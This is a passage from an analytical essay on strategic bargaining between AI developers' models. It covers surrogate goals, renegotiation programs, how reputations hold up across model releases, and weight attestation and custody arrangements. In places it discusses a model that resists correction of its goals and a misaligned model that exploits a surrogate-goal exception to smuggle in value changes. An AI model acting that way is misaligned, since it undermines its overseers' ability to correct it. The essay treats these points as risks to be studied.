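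The two sides could still name different lotteries and go to war. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a whole set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both sides. Under a further assumption about punishment, each side is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee both sides at least what the paper calls the Pareto meet minimum. This is the least that a side gets in any efficient outcome, one that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other.

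In the game over ten units, the least that either side gets in an efficient outcome is 3, so two tough models would average at least 3 units each instead of getting nothing. This assumes they can use a joint lottery, such as one that gives them an equal split 60 per cent of the time and a fight otherwise. But if the units could be divided in any proportion, one efficient outcome would give a side nothing, and the guarantee would be no better than fighting. The same is true of the war over the territory if the sides can divide it freely. The guarantee is most valuable when fighting is worse than complete surrender, as it might be in a nuclear war.

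The assumptions about punishment are open to doubt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda acknowledges that agents might bargain harder against any rival that renegotiates at all. It also says the program with sets needs reworking. That program offers its minimum to rivals unconditionally, so they have little to lose by becoming more aggressive. Making the offer conditional might solve this, but the Center has yet to confirm it formally.

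### How this differs from renegotiation-proofness

Farrell and Maskin study which punishments are renegotiation-proof, meaning that they survive even when both sides can cancel them after a breach. In a renegotiation program, the parties assume that they would both like to avoid a harmful fight, and they agree on what will replace it before any dispute arises. The program does not make the original threat renegotiation-proof.

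The terms of the replacement matter because they affect what each side will accept beforehand. A gains by accepting an offer of 4 units if it expects a war worth 2, but it will reject that offer if it expects a lottery worth 6. This does no harm if the lottery takes place, but if B turns out not to use a renegotiation program, A's higher demand may cause a real war.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers two conditions that a rival might insist on. The first, participation independence, requires an agent to demand the same amount whether or not its rival has agreed to the arrangement. The second, foreknowledge independence, also requires it to demand no more than it would have if it had known in advance that the rival wouldn't agree. An agent that demands 60 per cent either way, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the rival wouldn't agree, meets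 the first condition but not the second.

Repeated releases make the second condition hard to meet. A developer that has seen lotteries replace several fights may train its next model to ask for more, perhaps without realizing that the lotteries influenced that choice. If the developer then meets a rival that doesn't take part in the lotteries, the fight will actually happen.

Retraining also threatens the arrangement itself. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitments made through programs are at risk if someone can modify the code after the other side has inspected it. In the war over the territory, A gets nothing if it loses the lottery, while a war would still be worth 2 units on average. A would then gain by retraining its model to fight, although B would never agree to the change. Dividing the territory 6 to 4 would be safer than drawing lots for all of it, because neither side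 would then prefer war.

Commitments could also bind the developers' conduct instead of the models'. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements based on promises whose violation anyone can detect by watching what the parties do. Courts or reputation could enforce such promises, so a rival would not need to inspect the model.

In their example, two countries dispute a seaway, and each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both just announce claims, they get 2 each. If both send their navies, they go to war and get −10 each. The countries agree to write down their choices instead, and then to carry out an outcome that depends on what both have written. A country that would have received *v* now gets 0.6*v* + 2, except where the original outcome was war. There,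 the published table gives −5.5, not the −4 that the formula implies. With either figure, neither country does worse than before, and both lose less where they would have gone to war.

The countries can do this because some outcomes that they would normally avoid create extra value to share. The game over ten units has no extra value, because every outcome except a fight already uses all ten units. The developers therefore could not soften the fight while keeping the rest of the game in proportion.

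### Surrogate goals that a developer can remove

The same idea can protect a party that faces threats. A surrogate goal is a goal given to an agent so that others threaten that goal instead of what the agent's principal values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and the name comes from a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

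That post, Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines an agent that fears death threats and decides to care as much about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across as about staying alive. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses, the worst result is a useless sphere. Baumann argues that the surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners would have a reason to punish anyone who adopted such a goal.

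In the dispute over Bob's business, Bob could give his AI agent the goal of preventing Alice from burning $100. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead of spending it on advertisements against him. The agent would respond as before, but Bob would no longer lose $400 whenever it refused and Alice carried out her threat.

If Bob's agent is about to give in when Alice threatens to burn the money, Bob stands to lose $300. If he quickly removes the surrogate goal, the agent will refuse, Alice will burn her own money, and Bob will lose nothing. Alice can foresee this, so she may go back to threatening the advertisements.

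How much doubt she can tolerate depends on what each kind of threat costs her. Suppose she gains $200 if the agent gives in and must carry out her threat if it refuses. If Bob has removed the surrogate goal, the agent never gives in to a threat to burn money. The table shows the most that carrying out a burning threat can cost her before she no longer prefers it to the advertisements.

| Alice's confidence that the surrogate goal is still in place | Agent gives in to half of credible threats | Agent gives in to four fifths of credible threats |
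|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $100 |
| 95% | $86 | $50 |
| 90% | $73 | $14 |
| 75% | $40 | No amount works |
| 50% | No positive amount works | No amount works |

Bob can make up for slight doubt about the surrogate goal by training his agent to take smaller burning threats just as seriously, an adjustment that the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda allows for. The table also shows that an agent that often gives in needs a more credible surrogate goal, because Alice has more to lose by threatening a goal that may be gone.

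DiGiovanni's defence of assuming full credibility therefore holds for small doubts. Larger doubts make a qualitative difference, because no adjustment is enough and Alice threatens the advertisements again. A developer that can change its model overnight could easily cause that much doubt, unless the threat will be carried out before the change takes effect.

Bob does have a reason to keep the surrogate goal if he expects more threats, but only if later threateners would find out that he had removed it. If his agent gives in half the time, a threat to run advertisements costs him $350 on average and a threat to burn money costs him $150, so the surrogate goal saves him $200 per threat. Removing it at the last moment saves him $300 once, but if later threateners stop believing in it, he loses more than that after two further threats.

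Baumann considers an agent that has reason to remove the goal so that nobody can use it against the agent. One remedy is to make the agent value keeping its current goals. For a developer, that would mean building a model that doesn't want to be corrected, which conflicts with safe oversight. Baumann also cautions that ruling out all later changes may be a mistake, because the agent might discover other reasons to make them.

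Experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues raise a related difficulty. Besides fine-tuning, the researchers used ordinary software to call a language model in three steps. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method matched the model's normal responses to threats about as well as fine-tuning did, with fewer side effects. In scenarios where money might burn for unrelated reasons, it changed the model's choices by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuned models.

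But a surrogate goal implemented this way is not in the model's weights, so the model's owner can remove it without any training by switching off the extra steps. The method that interferes least with the model is therefore probably the least convincing to a threatener.

### Choices that close off these arrangements

Developers could rule out such arrangements long before they need them. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes choices that leave an AI unable to adopt a safe Pareto improvement from choices that leave its rivals with no reason to accept one.

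A rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval is an example of the first kind. It is a sensible precaution, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. It considers the added risk minimal, although a misaligned model might use the exception to pass off another change of values as a surrogate goal.

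The second kind of choice is more about order. An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to keep its demands moderate, because it cares about the threats they may provoke. If the developer sets the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb the threats, the developer has less reason to moderate them. Rivals may suspect this and refuse to redirect their threats toward the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks that surrogate goals may work only if developers adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

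A developer that got the order wrong could start again with a later release, first training in the surrogate goal and then letting the new model set its own demands. Rivals would have to believe that the old demands had not influenced the new ones, and that the developer, having just rewritten its model's goals, would not rewrite them again.

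## Reasons to trust the next version

A rival might trust a developer to leave its model's disposition alone because the developer has a record of doing so. The rival might also rely on a technical arrangement that makes changes difficult to carry out or easy to notice.

### Whose reputation counts

A new release replaces the model but not the developer, so their reputations rest on different evidence. A model's conduct in past disputes shows how that version behaves. The developer's reputation depends on how it preserved or changed the model's disposition at each release, and on whether it changed a model during a dispute. A rival may interact with a model thousands of times in a month, but it sees only a handful of releases in a year.

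A reputation takes a certain number of observations to build. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains reputation theory using the example of a firm that serves one customer after another.

| Firm's payoff, customer's payoff | Customer buys the customised product | Customer buys the standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes a high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm makes a low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

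Low effort always earns the firm 1 more, so in a single sale the firm chooses low effort and the customer buys the standard product. The firm would do better if it could commit to high effort, because customers buy the customised product when they think high effort is more than 50 per cent likely.

Now suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is a "commitment type", which always makes a high effort. A customer who buys the standard product must think a high effort is no more than 50 per cent likely, so if the firm makes one, the probability that it is committed at least doubles. After six such sales, that probability has risen from 1 per cent to at least 64 per cent, and customers buy the customised product from then on. An ordinary firm that always makes a high effort therefore goes unrewarded for at most six sales and then earns 2 from each, so customers' slight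 doubt about its type benefits it almost as much as a real commitment would.

A developer building a reputation for how it retrains would need six releases, which take more than a year at 69 days each, while a deployed model might get through six encounters in an afternoon.

### Why a good name wears out

The six-sale argument assumes that customers see exactly what the firm did. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) assume instead that customers see only a noisy signal, such as whether the product worked. They prove that if the firm's type never changes, customers eventually learn that an ordinary firm is ordinary, and its reputation disappears.

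An ordinary firm can't make a high effort every time. If customers expected it to, they would put a bad result down to bad luck and keep the same opinion of the firm, so the firm would have no reason to make the effort. It must therefore make less effort at least occasionally, and over many sales the results reveal this.

A firm is most tempted to lapse when its reputation is strongest. Suppose a committed firm's product works 90 per cent of the time and a careless firm's works 60 per cent. A customer who is 99 per cent sure that the firm is committed will still be 96 per cent sure after one failure. Each lapse does little damage to the firm's reputation, but the damage accumulates.

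A patient firm still does well on average, because most of its profit comes before customers find out. But a rival that meets a developer late in its history may get little protection from a reputation that was valuable at the start.

The result covers only behaviour that the firm would abandon if it considered only the current sale. This usually includes honest dealing, but not toughness in the game over ten units, where a tough model is already the best reply to a yielding one. A reputation for toughness therefore need not wear out in this way. But when it works, nobody challenges the model, so nobody learns whether it is still tough. Suppose a rival is certain that today's model is tough but thinks that each release has a 10 per cent chance of quietly softening it for good. After nine untested releases, the rival puts the chance that the model is still tough at 39 per cent, just below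 the 40 per cent at which it would train a tough model of its own.

### When a model may change unseen

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a theory of lasting reputation needs something to keep renewing people's uncertainty about whom they face. Retraining does this.

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models a competent firm that makes an effort so that customers won't mistake it for an inept one, which can only make a low effort. From time to time, a new owner, who may be competent or inept, takes over without customers noticing. Without these changes of owner, customers would become so sure the firm was competent that further results would hardly change their minds, and the firm would stop making an effort.

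For example, suppose a product works 90 per cent of the time with high effort and 50 per cent of the time with low effort. If the firm never changes owner, one failure might lower customers' confidence from 99.99 to 99.95 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a new owner in each period, and half of new owners are inept, confidence never settles above about 90 per cent, and a single failure lowers it to about 62 per cent. The firm then has a good reason to keep up its effort, provided the effort isn't too expensive. By analogy, a developer that might have changed its model since the last encounter has more reason to keep proving that it hasn't.

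The model in Phelan (2006), *Public trust and government betrayal*, is less comforting. Households decide whether to produce goods, and the government then either taxes them moderately or confiscates everything. A trustworthy government always taxes moderately, while an opportunistic one can do either. If a government's type were fixed, a patient opportunist would never confiscate, because doing so once would end all trust. But if the type can change without households seeing it, moderate taxation after a confiscation may come from a new, trustworthy government. Trust can then recover, so opportunists sometimes confiscate, however unlikely a change of type is.

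Mailath and Samuelson's survey adapts this model to a firm and its customers. The following figures assume that a developer has a 10 per cent chance each period of secretly replacing its AI model, and that half of the replacements always honour their agreements while the rest are opportunists.

| Periods of good conduct since the last betrayal | Rival's belief that the model always honours agreements | Chance that an opportunist betrays now | Overall chance of betrayal |
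|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 53% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 72% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 100% | 41% |
| 4 or more | 95% | 100% | 5% |

An opportunist can betray a rival at any time, but it is certain to do so once the rival trusts it. A rival should therefore be wary of a model that has only just regained a good reputation. A model that has kept its good reputation for longer is much more reassuring, because an opportunist would already have exploited the rival's trust.

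In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson find conditions under which reputation keeps nearly all its value after any history, even a bad one. The player must be very patient, and replacements must be rare, but not so rare that the chance of a committed replacement becomes negligible. That chance allows a player to rebuild a ruined reputation.

These conditions hold when the players meet very often. Two agents that meet every hour have 1,656 encounters in 69 days. If an agent needs six encounters to convince a rival, it benefits from its reputation in nearly all the rest. Agents that meet once or twice per release are more like Phelan's governments.

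### When the change is announced

All of these models of changing types assume that outsiders do not see the replacement. If the developer announces it, a rival has reason to discount the old version's record and fall back on its general opinion of the developer's models. With the figures in the table, the rival's trust would go to 50 per cent at once, whether it had been 5 or 95. An announcement therefore helps a developer whose current model has a bad reputation and hurts one whose model has a good reputation.

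Developers have a reason to announce some changes and hide others. In Mailath and Samuelson's 2001 model, inept newcomers are among those who buy excellent reputations, which they then run down. Similarly, a developer that wanted to exploit its partners would do best to change a model they trusted while keeping its name. OpenAI had an innocent reason for not announcing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but a partner could not have known that.

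If every change is announced, a model's type is fixed from one announcement to the next. A rival that catches a model cheating will then probably distrust it until it is replaced. At that point trust can return immediately rather than over several periods. But an opportunistic model has little to lose by cheating just before an announced replacement, unless the rival also blames the developer.

A reputation can sometimes survive a change of owner that customers know about. *Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) studies German doctors who sell their practices when they retire. Patients can see that the doctor has changed, and they learn how good the new one is after one treatment. The most profitable patients leave a bad doctor, so a practice with many of them is worth more to a good doctor, who can keep them. Good doctors therefore outbid bad ones for these practices, and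 the patients are right to stay after the sale.

Hakenes and Peitz also review work on brands, in which a firm puts a trusted name on a new product only if the product is good, because a bad one would damage sales of the old product. A developer with many satisfied partners has a similar reason to keep its next model honest. This incentive is weaker for threats, because a rival may go years without finding out whether the new model would fight, whereas patients can judge a doctor after one visit.

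### Commitment power that rivals cannot see

A developer usually knows better than its rivals how hard it would be to change its model. It may have spent heavily on making the model's disposition durable, or it may have a prompt ready that reverses it. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) gives conditions under which a developer gets no credit for having a model that is hard to change.

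In Li's model, a principal promises to reward an agent for some action. After the agent acts, the principal either keeps the promise or takes a default option. The default tempts some principals more than others, and only the principal knows how tempting it is. Li's main example is a borrower who offers an interest rate to an investor. If the borrower doesn't repay, a court takes her endowment, so a borrower with a large endowment has more reason to repay.

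When the investor knows the borrower's endowment, a borrower with 0.1 can credibly offer a rate of only 9 per cent and earns 0.083, while one with 0.75 can credibly offer 50 per cent, attracts a larger investment and earns 0.25. When the investor does not know it, both earn 0.083.

Suppose 80 per cent of borrowers have the large endowment and everyone offers 50 per cent. The investor, expecting some defaults, invests 0.2. Borrowers with large endowments repay and earn 0.1, while the others default and earn 0.3. A borrower who means to repay could instead offer slightly less than 20 per cent. If the investor were sure of repayment, he would still invest almost 0.2, and she would earn about 0.16. A borrower who means to default gains nothing from a lower rate, because she won't pay it, and she loses a little from the smaller investment. So the investor should conclude that the lower offer comes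 from someone who will repay, and the original arrangement breaks down.

The lower offer can't become the new arrangement either. If the investor took it as proof of a large endowment, borrowers with small endowments would make it too and then default. So every borrower offers 9 per cent, the most that the weakest can credibly promise. In this example, both kinds of borrower and the investor are worse off than when everyone offered 50 per cent.

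The result depends on the Intuitive Criterion, a rule for interpreting surprising offers. If one type of principal would lose by making an offer whatever the agent believed, and another type could gain, the agent must not attribute the offer to the first type. Li also assumes that principals differ only in their default option, that breaking the promise weakens the agent's reason to act, that stronger incentives cost the principal more, and that the two sides deal with each other only once. Li notes that earlier papers on repeated relationships found the opposite, that private information about commitment does affect the contract.

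The model fits AI developers' promises better than their threats. A developer might promise that its AI will share some gain if a rival first holds its own AI back. If this is a single deal and some developers could secretly reverse their AIs overnight, rivals will offer every developer the terms they would offer one that could do so.

Li concludes that disclosure helps only if it rules out the worst case. A credit rating that proved a borrower's endowment was at least 0.3 would raise her earnings from 0.083 to 0.183, even if she actually had 0.75. By the same reasoning, a developer could benefit greatly from proof that it cannot change a model in less than 30 days, but would gain nothing from evidence that developers take two months on average.

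### Checking today's model

A developer can prove which weights it is running to a rival that trusts the manufacturer of a specialised processor. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that would almost certainly change if any weight did. The processor computes the fingerprint of the weights it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer sealed inside it. The rival can then check that these are the same weights that outside testers examined. This check would reveal a mismatch like the one in METR's test of Mythos 5.2.

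The fingerprint covers only what the processor measures. A developer could change the system prompt, the filters or the tools without changing the weights, so the signed report has to include those as well. The report must also be recent and come from the machine handling the negotiation.

Chip makers already sell processors that can produce a signed record of what they are running, but security researchers have repeatedly extracted secret keys from such processors when they could handle them physically. A developer that runs its own data centre has the same physical access. Cryptographic proofs can show that an answer came from particular weights without anyone having to trust a chip, but for large models, producing such a proof has so far taken much more computing than producing the answer.

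Others can also identify a model without understanding it. Leskelä doubts that interpreting an AI's decisions would let others verify what it will do in a particular negotiation, especially if it is more capable than they are. An agent could also secretly change something in its surroundings that an inspector would not think to check, and only then become transparent.

A rival that gets no proof can test for silent changes by sending the same harmless questions at intervals and comparing the answers. A single changed answer means little, because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. If the old version gives a certain answer 50 per cent of the time and the new one 60 per cent, the rival needs nearly 400 answers from each to detect the change four times out of five, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A daily test would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Combining many questions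 makes the test more sensitive, but a developer that recognised the questions could send them to the old model.

An alarm from these tests shows that the model has changed, often in an irrelevant way, such as in its writing style. Retraining that affected only serious threats might leave every ordinary answer unchanged. The tests are better suited to checking that a promise is being kept, where quick detection reduces the gain from breaking it, than to checking that a threat is still in place.

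Letting a rival inspect the model itself would reveal more, but it can be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong. The inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, which the other side could then attack, so the country refuses and the war takes place. A developer has the same problem if access to its model would show a rival how to manipulate the model.

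DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to disclose information only to a party whose own commitment device meets certain conditions, such as not exploiting the information. They prove that, in theory, such devices make fully efficient agreements possible. They also say that current systems lack these abilities, and the protection would fail if a developer could alter its device after the disclosure.

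### Binding tomorrow's model

Even if a developer perfectly proves what its current weights are, it can still deploy a new model tomorrow. To reassure a rival about the next version, it has to give up some of its power to change the model or deploy a different one.

One approach is to make the disposition itself resist fine-tuning. Researchers have developed such methods mainly for models with published weights, to stop users from removing safeguards. During training, they simulate an attacker fine-tuning the model and adjust the weights to make the attack less effective. These defences have often held against the attacks their designers tried, then failed when the data or training settings changed. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to last longer, but developers can't use that method here because a willingness to fight is not a piece of knowledge.

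Even a method that worked perfectly against users would do little to bind the developer. The developer probably still has a copy of the model from before the resistance training, and it can deploy another model or put a filter in front of this one. At most, the method makes changes slower and more expensive. A rival also couldn't check whether the model resists fine-tuning without trying to fine-tune it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's bargaining disposition can survive a determined attempt by its developer to remove it.

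Custody is more promising because it limits deployment as well as training. A third party could hold the only key that authorises changes to the model, its instructions and its filters, and the processors handling the negotiation would run only what that key had authorised. To guard against a dishonest custodian, the developer could divide the key among five organisations and require any three of them to approve a change.

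Custody can also set a fixed revision lag. Suppose the custodians publish each request for a change when they receive it, and sign the change exactly 90 days after the developer asks. With the earlier figures, a lag of 69 rounds was enough to deter a challenger, so 90 days is more than enough if the agents meet daily. The challenger can't shorten the fight by waiting until just before a release, because the 90 days start only when the developer asks for a change, and everybody can see whether it has already asked. Li's result also favours this kind of assurance, because it sets a minimum.

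The arrangement fails if the developer can negotiate through an unregistered model, so the rival has to refuse to deal with any agent that can't prove it is the registered one. Refusing is easier in an ordinary negotiation than in a conflict, where a developer may be able to attack or retaliate with any model it has. The custodians might also give in to a government, or release the developer early for a fee, as the insurer in the earlier example could. No AI developer seems to have handed over control of its updates to reassure a rival, so the evidence for custody comes from theory and from the arrangement's separate parts.

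Leskelä considers a more ambitious third party, an AI arbitrator with far more computing power than the agents it serves, which would judge whether they meant to keep their commitments. Several agents could build it together so that none could secretly bias it. But running it might use more resources than the extra cooperation was worth, and greater intelligence might not be enough for the task, since people still cannot fully explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. Leskelä expects that an arbitrator would have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. A custodian has an easier task because it only has to control changes, not judge intentions.

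### Binding and correcting

The better these methods work, the harder it is to repair a model that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o after a few days, but a 90-day lock would have kept it in service until late July. The fault in a model trained to retaliate might be that it mistakes an accident for an attack.

Suppose a developer would gain 2 units more by binding its model than from an equal split, but would lose 200 if the model had a serious fault that it couldn't correct. Binding is then a mistake if such a fault is more than 1 per cent likely. Developers may find it hard to estimate so small a probability for a disposition nobody has seen in a real conflict. Much of the harm would also fall on customers and bystanders, so a developer that counted only its own losses would bind its models too readily.

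A developer that can correct its model can also use that power to give in to a rival or break an agreement, so deals that would benefit both sides may fail because neither trusts the other's next release. Safety rules have the same weakness, because a developer that can quickly remove a safeguard can't fully reassure anyone that it will stay in place.

An exception for emergencies might reduce the conflict between these aims. The custodians could approve an immediate change if independent engineers confirmed a fault. A developer that was losing a fight would then have a reason to invent a fault, but the engineers wouldn't have to catch every lie. Suppose they accept three in ten false claims, the developer can make only one claim per dispute, and the lock otherwise lasts for as long as the dispute matters. A challenger still loses on average if its loss from a fight is more than about 43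 per cent of its gain when the developer gives in.

Promises need fewer of these safeguards than threats do. If a developer has promised that its model will cooperate, the custodians can let it switch the model off at any time but forbid it to deploy one that cheats. When the model is off, the partner loses some business but isn't exploited. A developer that has threatened retaliation can't keep the option of switching the model off, because the rival wants it switched off.
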